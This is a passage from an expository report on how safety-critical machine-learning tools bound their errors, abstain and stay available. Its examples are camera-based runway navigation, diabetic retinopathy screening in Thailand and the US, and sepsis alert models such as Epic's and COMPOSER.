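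The formula covers only one faulty corner at a time. With one faulty corner, the other three still supply six measurements for the six unknowns. With two, only four good measurements remain, and some combinations of errors fit a wrong position perfectly. The test can detect some two-corner faults, such as the misplaced far end, but no finite protection level would cover them all.

Bruvik and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with a runway 3 km long and 50 m wide, a camera image 4,000 pixels across and a typical error of one pixel per coordinate. At 2 km from the runway, the protection level was over 700 m along the direction of flight, but between 24 and 52 m for sideways position and height. When the camera faces the runway head-on, a small change in distance looks almost the same in the image as a small change in the aircraft's pitch, so the image provides little information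 about distance. An error of one pixel in 4,000 is very small, but the resulting position estimate can still be too uncertain to use safely.

When another instrument supplies the aircraft's orientation, the protection levels at 2 km fall sharply, to under 140 m along the flight path, about 2.5 m sideways and about 6 m in height. The height figure is below the strictest vertical alert limit for a Category I approach, 10 m, but 140 m is well above the horizontal limit of 40 m. The risk budget in the simulation is also 50 times what ICAO allows for a whole approach. Adding points along the runway edges lowers the level along the flight path too. At 1 km, with the orientation unknown, it falls from over 400 m with four points to about 32 m with 20.

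These bounds are calculated, and nobody has yet compared them with real errors in flight. *Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026), a proposal for tracking vehicles in road tunnels, recommends calling such a figure a candidate bound until there is evidence of how often the figure contains the error, how often the system wrongly indicates that it is safe, and how quickly it warns. Bruvik and colleagues also say that operational use requires validated uncertainties and a limit on the network's real fault rate.

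Decades of monitoring support the fault probabilities assumed for GPS. No such record exists for runway networks, and Bruvik and colleagues chose a fault probability of 1 in 10,000 without data. About 30,000 independent corner predictions without a fault would support that figure with 95% confidence. This would take 7,500 images if the corners fail independently, or 30,000 if they tend to fail together. The new version of LARD has about 110,000 images, but they are renderings from satellite pictures and flight simulators, so testing on them would measure the fault rate only for renderings.

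### Faults that affect several corners at once

The calculation also assumes that corners fail independently, which is harder to defend because all four predictions come from one network and one image. In the mistake that Valentin and colleagues illustrate, the network misplaces the far end of the runway, which moves two corners together. Similarly, when Klushyn and colleagues tested their method on photographs of people, the network often confused left and right legs, which displaced knees and ankles together.

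Even a weak correlation between faults would use up the risk budget. If faults are independent, two or more corners are wrong in about 6 images per 100 million, which is negligible. But if the same cause displaced a second corner in one of every 100 images with a faulty corner, double faults would occur in 4 images per million. Because the method counts every fault it does not monitor as dangerous, these double faults alone would use 40% of the budget. If the same cause displaced a second corner in one of every 40 such images, they would use all of it.

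Valentin and colleagues note that if the errors in all the corners are perfectly correlated, the corners can fit a wrong position exactly, so the test cannot detect the error. A plausible example is an airport with two parallel runways of the same size. If the first stage picks the wrong runway, the network may find its four corners perfectly and the test will pass, but the computed position will be off by the distance between the runways. More points along the runway edges would not help, since they would be on the wrong runway too. Another sensor might help, because it is unlikely to make the same mistake.

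### Repeated queries to one network: a 2021 study on city streets

An earlier project got its redundancy differently, by querying one network repeatedly. In *Data-Driven Protection Levels for Camera and 3D Map-based Safe Urban Localization*, Gupta and Gao (2021) trained a network to compare a camera image from a car with a three-dimensional map and estimate the error in the car's assumed position. They then queried it from 24 other assumed positions, each shifted by a known amount of up to a metre in each direction. Once the shifts are subtracted, all 24 estimates should agree. They treated disagreement as a sign of uncertainty and widened the protection level accordingly.

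They tested the method on a drive through Karlsruhe kept out of the training data, with a permitted risk of 0.01. When they used only the network's uncertainty estimate, the error exceeded the protection level 5% of the time sideways and along the road, and 2% of the time vertically. When they added the 24 extra queries and gave outlying outputs less weight, the rate fell to 1% or less in every direction.

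This came with many false alarms, at rates of 47% sideways, 40% along the road and 14% vertically, on a weighted measure that Gupta and Gao defined themselves. When they lowered the permitted risk below 0.01, either the failure rate did not fall to match or the protection levels and false alarms rose significantly. They suggest that their uncertainty estimates may not be accurate for rarer errors.

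Later work has set stricter targets than the 2021 requirement of 0.01, but under different conditions. Bruvik and colleagues use a risk budget a thousand times smaller, but for simulated images with assumed error and fault rates. Liu and colleagues trained networks to output conservative bounds and evaluated them at a risk of 0.001. They report that in their experiments the bounds were tighter than those from earlier methods and still covered the errors. However, their real data were errors in satellite signals, and the guarantee applies only at the percentiles enforced in training unless further assumptions hold. Neither study shows that a camera system can meet a limit stricter than 0.01 on real images.

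### Independent checks for a diagnosis or a text answer

The runway test works because it has more measurements than unknowns and because the runway's dimensions come from a survey, not from the network. A diagnostic tool that outputs "sick" or "healthy" has no spare measurement. It may use dozens of laboratory values, but no exact law connects them to the diagnosis the way geometry connects four corners to a position.

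The Karlsruhe results suggest that running the same model several times can reveal some errors, but it cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. Suppose a language model gives a wrong answer to 10% of questions. If the errors were independent between runs, five runs would all be wrong on one question in 100,000. If instead the model has learned a falsehood that it always repeats on 8% of questions, five runs will agree on a wrong answer for 8,000 questions in 100,000. A user who took agreement as a sign of integrity would be most confident in these wrong answers. Using several different models may help less than expected if they learned from much the same material.

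A better substitute is evidence that can be wrong for different reasons than the answer it checks. *Unsupervised Quality Prediction for Improved Single-Frame and Weighted Sequential Visual Place Recognition* (2023) gives a small example without runway geometry, checking a camera system's estimate of its location against a second estimate obtained by a different method. Some text answers can be checked in a similar way. A programmer can run generated code against tests written by someone else, and a reader can compare a quotation with its source. Each check covers only part of the answer, since code can pass every test and still fail on a case nobody thought of. When a doctor needs advice on which of two treatments would suit a patient, no comparable check is available.

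In medicine, the second source is often only loosely connected to the first. A developer could check a tool's detection of pneumonia on a chest X-ray against the patient's temperature and blood oxygen, but some patients with pneumonia have normal readings and many people with a fever don't have pneumonia. A strict consistency test would therefore reject many correct diagnoses, and a lenient one would pass many wrong ones. The developer could measure both rates on past patients, but would probably not get close to one in 100,000. A tool can also abstain on patients unlike those in its training data. This requires no second source, but it doesn't catch confident mistakes on familiar kinds of patients.

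## Eye screening in Thai clinics: an accurate tool that often gave no answer

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness if nobody catches it early. Google developed a neural network that checks photographs of the retina for the disease. If a photograph is too blurred or dark, the network labels it ungradable and gives no result. Thai clinics began using the tool in a study in December 2018, and ungradable photographs caused many of the problems that followed.

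Thailand had good reasons to want such a tool. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), the country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, and its health ministry aimed to screen 60% of those patients every year, or 13,500 per specialist. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the photographs to a specialist elsewhere. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that nurses typically emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks and got the answers one to two weeks later. MIT Technology Review reports waits of up to ten weeks. Google's tool could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

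### Accuracy on gradable photographs

The evidence for the tool's accuracy was strong. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared it with human graders on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. A panel of international specialists supplied the correct grades. For disease serious enough to refer, the tool's sensitivity was 97%, against 74% for the human graders, and its specificity was 96%, against their 98%.

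The sensitivity and specificity describe only the 25,326 gradable photographs, about 85% of the original collection of nearly 30,000. The other 15% or so were ungradable.

When Google launched the Thai programme, the South China Morning Post reported an accuracy of 95% for the tool and 74% for opticians or eye doctors. The 74% is probably the human graders' sensitivity rather than their accuracy. Graders who detect 74% of sick patients and correctly clear 98% of healthy ones have an overall accuracy above 74% unless every patient is sick.

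### Eleven clinics over eight months

Beede and colleagues visited 11 clinics in two provinces over eight months, watching nurses screen patients and interviewing them. *AI-enhanced rapid diagnostic testing platform for mass opisthorchiasis screening* (2025), a paper on liver fluke that also summarises the eye study, reports that the clinics screened 30 to 200 patients a day, on two to eight days a month.

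MIT Technology Review reports that the tool rejected more than a fifth of the photographs. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans, but the nurses often worked in poor light and photographed dozens of patients an hour. Under the study's original rules, a patient whose photograph was rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. The new procedure could therefore be worse for these patients than the one used before the study, in which a specialist looked at the emailed photograph and decided whether the trip was necessary.

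Nurses were frustrated when the tool rejected photographs of eyes that looked healthy to them. Some spent time retaking or editing photographs to get them accepted. Others discouraged patients from joining the study, according to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*. Several had hoped that the tool would support their own readings, which doctors tended to dismiss, but a rejection gave them no result to show the doctor.

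The internet connection caused a different problem. The tool ran on remote computers, and Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* gives an upload time of 60 to 90 seconds per photograph. If a clinic uploaded one photograph of each eye for 200 patients, one after another, the uploads alone would take about seven to ten hours. One nurse said that her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours, although people had been waiting since six in the morning. When the connection failed altogether, patients had to wait longer or come back another day.

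When the tool worked, nurses could identify a positive result at once and refer the patient sooner. Beede described one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, as "unstoppable" with it.

### Which property each problem affected

The quality check protects integrity. If the tool graded a photograph too dark to show the damage, the grade could be wrong without anyone noticing. The "ungradable" label warns the nurse before she relies on such a grade. A GPS receiver does much the same when it withdraws a position.

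But a receiver calculates a bound on its error, whereas the quality check only judges whether the photograph is good enough to grade. It cannot catch a wrong grade on a sharp photograph, and a photograph can be sharp even if the patient is unlike anyone in the training data. Quality checks also make mistakes. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* measured them for a different tool, sold by Zeiss, on 20,489 eyes that field workers in India had photographed with handheld cameras. The tool accepted 91% of the gradable eyes but also 35% of the ungradable ones, and only about 59% of its rejections were correct.

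If the tool rejects 21% of photographs, availability per photograph is at most 79%, and any results that arrive after the patient has gone home would lower it further. Availability per patient may be lower still. If each eye is photographed once and rejections are independent, 38% of patients would have at least one photograph rejected. If both of a patient's photographs were always rejected together, the share would be 21%.

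An internet failure partway through a screening day breaks continuity, because the tool was working when the session began and the clinic had called in patients expecting it to keep working. It also reduces availability, but an outage of the same length would do less harm if the clinic knew about it the day before. Running the model on a computer in the clinic would remove the need to upload images, but the clinic would still need another fix, such as better lighting, to reduce rejections.

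### Coverage and error among answered cases

Researchers who study abstention treat a tool as two functions. In the notation of *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), f produces the answer, and g equals 1 if the tool gives that answer and 0 if it abstains. Two quantities then describe the tool's performance:

coverage = photographs graded ÷ photographs submitted

error among answered cases = wrong grades ÷ photographs graded

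The second quantity is usually called selective risk. Coverage is similar to availability, but it includes only photographs that reach the tool, so an internet failure does not lower it.

The tool typically computes a confidence score for each case and answers if the score reaches a threshold. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a paper on checking scientific claims, moves the threshold from 0 to 1, records risk and coverage at each setting, and plots one against the other to give the risk–coverage curve. In this invented example, a tool receives 1,000 photographs.

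| Photographs graded | Wrong grades | Coverage | Error among answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 10% |
| 900 | 63 | 90% | 7% |
| 790 | 40 | 79% | 5.1% |
| 500 | 10 | 50% | 2% |

As the tool rejects more photographs, it loses more right grades for each wrong one it prevents. Rejecting the worst 100 photographs prevents 37 wrong grades and loses 63 right ones, or 1.7 right grades for every wrong one. Lowering coverage from 79% to 50% prevents another 30 wrong grades but loses another 260 right ones, or almost nine for every wrong one.

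*The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) says that error can be lowered only by reducing coverage, the share of cases the tool answers. As with satellite navigation, better equipment can improve both. Rejecting cases lowers error only if the tool's confidence score tends to be lower for wrong answers. If the score carried no information, the tool would reject right and wrong grades in equal proportion, and the error among answered cases would stay at 10% however many photographs it rejected.

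Refusing more cases can therefore make the same tool look more accurate. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), on language models, adjusts one system's threshold until its coverage matches the other's before comparing their errors. *Knowing When Not to Answer* reports the error at 80% and 90% coverage, along with the area under the whole curve. The area is a convenient summary for researchers, but a clinic runs the tool at one threshold and needs to know the error and coverage at that threshold.

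A designer can also start from the error rate that users can tolerate. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* sets a maximum error rate among answered cases and uses a labelled sample to find a threshold for answering that meets this limit with a stated confidence. Among the tools that meet the limit, the best is the one that answers the largest share of cases. However, the guarantee holds only under the operating conditions that the sample represents.

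### Effective sensitivity and specificity

The effect on patients depends on what happens after the tool rejects a photograph. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% on gradable photographs, 21% of patients have ungradable ones, and the clinic refers all of those patients to a specialist. The table shows the outcomes for 1,000 healthy and 1,000 sick people.

| | Healthy | Sick |
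|---|---|---|
| Ungradable, so referred | 210 | 210 |
| Graded as diseased, so referred | 40 | 711 |
| Graded as healthy, so sent home | 750 | 79 |
| Total referred | 250 | 921 |

The clinic refers 250 of the 1,000 healthy people, 210 of them because the tool could not grade their photographs. The tool's specificity is 95%, but the effective specificity, the share of healthy people not referred by the screening process as a whole, is 75%.

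A referral helps a sick patient only if the patient attends. If everyone with a positive grade attends but only half of those with ungradable photographs do, 816 of the 1,000 sick patients (711 + 105) see a specialist. That is an effective sensitivity of about 82%, compared with 90% for the tool alone. If all the ungraded patients attended, it would be 92%. Effective sensitivity exceeds the tool's 90% only if more than 90% of the ungraded patients attend.

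The attendance figure and the equal share of ungradable photographs among healthy and sick people are both assumptions. If 30% of the sick had ungradable photographs, and half of those people attended, effective sensitivity would fall to 78%.

Making the tool grade every photograph could get more sick patients to a specialist, but it would also give more of them a false all-clear. Suppose its sensitivity on the poor photographs were 60%. It would find 126 of the 210 sick patients with such photographs, more than the 105 who attend after a refusal, and effective sensitivity would rise to about 84%. But the other 84 would get a false all-clear, more than doubling the total from 79 to 163. A developer who counted only the sick patients who reach a specialist would switch off the quality check, while one with a separate limit on unwarned errors might have to keep it and find another way to help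 the ungraded patients.

During the study, Google's researchers changed the rules so that eye specialists reviewed each ungradable photograph alongside the patient's medical records before deciding on a referral (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). If the specialists in the example could rule out disease in two-thirds of the healthy people with ungradable photographs, referrals of healthy people would fall from 250 to 110, and effective specificity would rise from 75% to 89% with no change to the model. The extra review adds work for the specialists, whose shortage was the reason for using the tool.

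### The American trial of IDx-DR

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) tested another tool, IDx-DR, on 900 people with diabetes at American primary care clinics and reported how often it could give a result. Michael Abràmoff had founded the company that makes the tool. The trial led the US Food and Drug Administration to authorise IDx-DR, its first authorisation of an AI system that makes a diagnosis autonomously.

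| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% | above 85% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% | above 82.5% |
| Imageability | 96.1% | 94.6% to 97.3% | none stated |

Imageability is the share of patients whose photographs the tool could grade, so it measures coverage per patient, and readers can use it to work out the effective figures. If clinics referred every patient with ungradable photographs, they would refer about 128 of every 1,000 healthy people, an effective specificity of 87%. The tool in the Thai example has a higher specificity (95% against 90.7%), but under the same rule, clinics using it would refer almost twice as many healthy people to a specialist.

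Abràmoff and colleagues reported imageability without stating a minimum for it. A tool that could grade only 79% of patients might have met both stated requirements, as long as it graded those patients well. The 96.1% figure also applies to particular operating conditions, in which the people who took the photographs had completed a standard training course.

Staff can sometimes recover a missing result during the same visit. *Diabetic Retinopathy Telemedicine Outcomes With Artificial Intelligence-Based Image Analysis* reviews 1,052 consecutive patients screened with IDx-DR in primary care at an American institution over 18 months. If the first photographs were ungradable, staff widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and tried again. This can raise availability without lowering the quality threshold, and it spares some patients a second trip.

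### Later results from Thailand and India

The Thai study eventually covered nine sites and 7,651 patients. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022) reports that the tool was 94.7% accurate, so the early difficulties in the clinics did not mean that its grades were poor. But the programme referred 31.5% of patients, including those whose photographs could not be graded. At that rate, about 850,000 of the 2.7 million people the ministry wanted to screen each year would need an appointment with one of the 200 specialists.

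*Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a comment on the study in The Lancet Digital Health in 2022, considers the evidence for the tool's accuracy sound but notes that slow internet and camera problems remained unsolved. It also leaves open whether patients who get an immediate result are more likely to attend their referral. This matters because, in the example above, effective sensitivity ranges from 82% to 92% depending on attendance alone.

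The best evidence on accuracy in routine use comes from India. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, took a random sample of 4,537 patients from the more than 600,000 the tool had screened. For severe or worse retinopathy, its sensitivity was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%. The tool graded all the severe cases it missed as moderate disease, so none of those patients got an all-clear. Many of the researchers work for Google, but random sampling from actual use is a much stronger design than a test on selected photographs. Sensitivity and specificity do not measure how many patients went home without a grade.

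To expand the programme, Google and the company Perceptra plan to offer AI eye screening to one million underserved people in Thailand. Google Research says that its partners' patients can now get a diagnosis in as little as two minutes. That figure applies to patients whose photographs the tool can grade, when the connection is working.

Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026) lists three other tools in use in the United States: EyeArt, AEYE-DS and LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR). It also describes an independent evaluation of 20,258 consecutive screening episodes in England, which supported using software in place of the first human grader. People would then assess every case in which the software found disease and a random 10% of the cases it cleared. The random check would show how often the software wrongly clears a patient, an error the clinic would otherwise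 be unlikely to notice.

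## Sepsis alerts in hospitals: missed cases, excess alarms and a model switched off by its users

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, and early treatment improves the chance of survival. Staff often struggle to recognise sepsis in time because signs such as fever and a fast pulse have many other causes. Many hospitals therefore use software that reviews each patient's records and alerts staff when the risk looks high.

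The Epic Sepsis Model is one of the most widely used of these tools. Its developer, Epic Systems, supplied software to 56% of American hospitals and health systems, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI). Epic released the first version in 2018. The model calculates a risk score between 0 and 100 from data in the patient's record and updates it about every 15 minutes. Many of its alerts were false and others came too late to help, a different problem from that of the Thai eye-screening tool, which often gave nurses no result.

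### The 2021 validation

Epic's information sheet gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found an area of 0.63 using the records of 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The table shows the outcomes for an alert threshold of 6, with some counts worked out by subtraction.

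| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model had a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%, and it triggered alerts in 18% of hospital stays. Staff would have had to assess about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis, and the alerts would have missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

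The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures is partly due to how sepsis was defined. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told University of Michigan IHPI that Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and that it had dated onset from when a clinician intervened. Billing practices vary between hospitals, and clinicians sometimes miss sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one that federal agencies use. Singh thought Epic's definition was not the clinically useful one, but he did not think the company had made a mistake in its analysis.

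Even if the area had been 0.83, a hospital could not have used it to predict the number of false alarms, because the area doesn't depend on how common sepsis is. Michigan had 14 stays without sepsis for every stay with it. If half the stays had involved sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given a positive predictive value of about 66% instead of 12%, with no change in the area. *Transforming sepsis management* (2025), a review, therefore recommends reporting sensitivity and positive predictive value at the alert threshold as well as the area.

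The figure of eight patients per case counts each patient once and allows sepsis to appear at any later point in the stay. Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) reports that staff would assess 109 patients per case if they instead reassessed a patient every time the score passed the threshold, looking for sepsis within the next four hours.

Epic disputed the study's conclusions. Its spokesperson told TechTarget that the model is meant to find patients whom clinicians might otherwise miss, and that it would probably have found 183 of them in the Michigan data. These were septic patients who triggered an alert and had not received antibiotics in time. Finding them is a real benefit, but they made up only one in every 38 patients who triggered an alert. Whether finding one is worth 38 assessments depends on how long each assessment takes and how much harm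 a delay does. A score called net benefit is meant to express this trade-off in one number.

Epic also objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which flags many patients, and had skipped the tuning that should come before real use. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model, which already missed 67% of cases, would have missed even more. The objection about tuning is stronger, and Epic later built local tuning into its revised model.

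### Alerts that come after treatment has begun

A correct alert is of little use to a doctor who has already ordered antibiotics. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues examined how much of the model's performance came from such alerts in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). They used 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They counted the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (which can reveal that tissues are short of oxygen) as a sign that clinicians had begun to act. They calculated the model's performance three times, each time with fewer of its scores.

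| Scores included | Area under the curve | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the criteria and before the first order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

An area this close to 0.5 means the model did no better than chance before clinicians acted. The positive predictive value supports this, since an alerted patient had a 5% chance of sepsis, about the same as any other patient in the hospital.

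The timing of clinicians' orders helps to explain the drop. In 85% of septic stays, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria. The model used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed them could raise the score. Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs contain information about the outcome the model is meant to predict. A model with this flaw can appear accurate on old records even if it flags only patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis.

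Leakage is probably only part of the explanation. The model also had less data early in a stay, with a median of 22 clinical orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 when the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its area under the curve also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, though less than that of Epic's model, which fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The orders are also an imperfect sign of what the clinician thought. A lactate test was the first order in 47% of septic stays, and a doctor who orders one may not yet be sure enough to treat, so an alert could still help.

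Epic's spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that other organisations had used the same model in different workflows and published positive effects on patients. Results vary widely, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside evaluations of the first version found areas under the curve between 0.47 and 0.83.

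Timeliness needs a requirement of its own, because none of the usual measures includes a deadline. One way to write it is as a sensitivity with a time limit:

timely sensitivity = septic patients with an alert before staff act ÷ all septic patients

In the Michigan data this was about 20%, compared with 79% when late alerts counted as successes. A sepsis alert is the tool's ordinary output, and its deadline depends on the patient's illness and the staff's decisions. The time-to-alert in aviation is different because it limits how long a system may take to warn of its own errors.

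Sepsis alerts may need to come earlier than developers assume. Many models learn to predict when a patient will meet Sepsis-3, an international definition based on suspected infection and failing organs. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. By that standard, an alert four hours before onset could be three hours late. However, the survey covered only eight cases, and clinicians reading a written case may suspect sepsis sooner than a doctor on a busy ward would.

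More complex software isn't necessarily faster. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* on a study of data from 2019 and 2020. The first version of Epic's sepsis model was less timely than simpler scoring rules, although it was more accurate at its highest thresholds.

### The shutdown of April 2020

Michigan Medicine paused the model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems, counting at most one per patient per day. Between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of patients fell by 35%,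 from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363.

The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which explains part of the rise. If none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would have amounted to 14% of the 6,634 remaining patients. The rest of the increase came from about 410 additional alerts a day, which could have been correct alerts for very sick patients or false alarms.

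Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call the alerts spurious and attribute them to dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it is used on. In their account, the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis because many of the new patients had fevers caused by a virus. One of them chaired the hospital committee that switched the model off, so they knew the case at first hand. But Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their counts cannot show how many of the extra alerts were false. Wong, Cao and colleagues also point out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time.

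The model kept producing scores throughout, with no notice that conditions had changed. Nurses noticed the problem, and the committee acted on it. If the scores became unreliable when the patients changed, the warning took weeks, while ICAO allows five minutes for a warning to an aircraft en route.

Staff also notice excess alerts more easily than missing ones. Nurses can see that there are too many alerts because they have to answer each one. If the pandemic had made the model alert too rarely, they could not have told from the lack of alerts whether the patients were well or the model had stopped detecting sepsis.

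An automatic count of patients triggering alerts could catch both rises and falls. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the average share of patients triggering alerts across the 24 hospitals stayed between 9% and 10%. It rose to 11% in the second week of cases, 15% in the third and 21% in the fourth. A limit of 12% would have triggered a review in the third week, about a week before the Michigan pause, with no false alarms in the preceding two months. A single hospital's figures would vary more, so its limits would have to be wider. The count would show that something had changed and somebody should check, but not whether the alerts were wrong.

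Finlayson and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring, along with an easy way for staff to report concerns. Their checklist also covers more routine causes of dataset shift, such as a software update that changes the definition of a variable. A hospital that switches the model off also loses the correct alerts, and it needs another way to screen patients in the meantime.

### COMPOSER and unfamiliar patients

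*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a model built at the University of California San Diego to predict whether sepsis will begin within the next four hours. If a patient's data are unlike the data it was trained on, perhaps because of a typing error, missing tests or an unusual condition, the model labels the case "indeterminate" instead of making a prediction. The researchers developed and tested it on data from 515,720 patients in two American health systems.

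COMPOSER uses conformal prediction to reject unfamiliar cases, not to set the width of error ranges. In the method's basic form, the developer first sets aside a group of calibration patients whose data played no part in training. Each of them gets a strangeness score, which might be the distance between that patient's data and the most similar patients in the training set. When a new patient arrives, the software calculates the same score and compares it with the calibration group:

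p = (calibration patients at least as strange + 1) ÷ (calibration patients + 1)

If 19 of 999 calibration patients are at least as strange as the new one, p is 20 ÷ 1,000, or 2%. If the developer has set the limit at 5%, the software marks the case as indeterminate.

The method assumes that new patients and the calibration patients could have been drawn at random from the same population. A new patient's score is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of 1,000, so the chance that it is among the strangest 50 is 5%. The method therefore guarantees that the software will reject no more than about 5% of ordinary patients.

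There is no similar guarantee for unusual patients, because they break the assumption. Whether the software catches them depends on how well the strangeness score reflects what is unusual about them. A check on the inputs can detect a kind of patient the model has never seen, but it may miss a change in what familiar signs mean. For example, a patient with COVID-19 might have the same temperature, pulse and breathing rate as many earlier patients with bacterial sepsis. The data would look familiar, so the software would give a prediction even though the meaning of a fever had changed.

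The rejection rate could still be useful as a warning about the whole tool. If a hospital expected 5% of cases to be indeterminate and the figure rose to 15%, the calibration group would no longer represent its patients, and staff could investigate before nurses complained. Nurses would also need to see which cases were labelled indeterminate, because if those cases produced no alert, they could mistake them for low risk.

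COMPOSER has been in use at two emergency departments in San Diego, where the alert goes to nurses. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* compares 6,217 septic patients treated before and after its introduction, between January 2021 and April 2023. The team set the alert threshold for a sensitivity of 80%. Earlier work had found a positive predictive value of 20.1% at that sensitivity, or about four false alarms for every correct alert, despite a very high area under the curve of 0.938 to 0.945 in emergency departments.

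*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025), from the same group, reports that deployment was associated with a 17% relative reduction in deaths from sepsis in hospital. If 10 in every 100 septic patients had died before deployment, that would mean 8.3 afterwards. This is better evidence of usefulness than any accuracy figure because it concerns what happened to patients. But a before-and-after study cannot fully separate the tool's effect from that of other changes, and the period included several waves of COVID-19. A trial that randomly assigned departments or patients to the tool would give stronger evidence. The comparison also covers the model, alert and nurses' response together, so it doesn't show how much the "indeterminate" label contributed.

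The San Diego group has since added a second check, which runs before any alert when COMPOSER's score is uncertain. A language model assesses 19 possible diagnoses, including severe sepsis and conditions that resemble it, such as heart failure and pulmonary embolism.

### Epic's revised model

The 2021 results are for Epic's original model, and Epic released its replacement in 2022. The replacement is a different type of model, a large set of decision trees, and it learns from each hospital's own records, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still had the original.

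Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated the new version during real use in 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. To make the comparison fair, they set the threshold at each site to give a sensitivity of 60%.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
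| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Septic encounters excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Median lead over clinicians, when the alert was correct | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

The new version did better than the first at every site and on every measure. On the same patients, the first version had an area under the curve of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14%. Label leakage also seems much reduced. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians had acted, the new version's area under the curve fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

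MetroHealth had the highest area under the curve but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon or Emory, because sepsis is rarer among its patients. A hospital that compared sites or products by area alone would misrank their false-alarm rates. It also couldn't copy another hospital's threshold. Emory's threshold of 37 would catch well under 60% of cases at Michigan, where catching 60% required a threshold of 14.

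The fifth row of the table concerns availability. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all septic patients at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the effective sensitivity there from 60% to 42%, and puts it between 48% and 54% at the other sites. Faster blood tests would reduce the gap without any change to the model.

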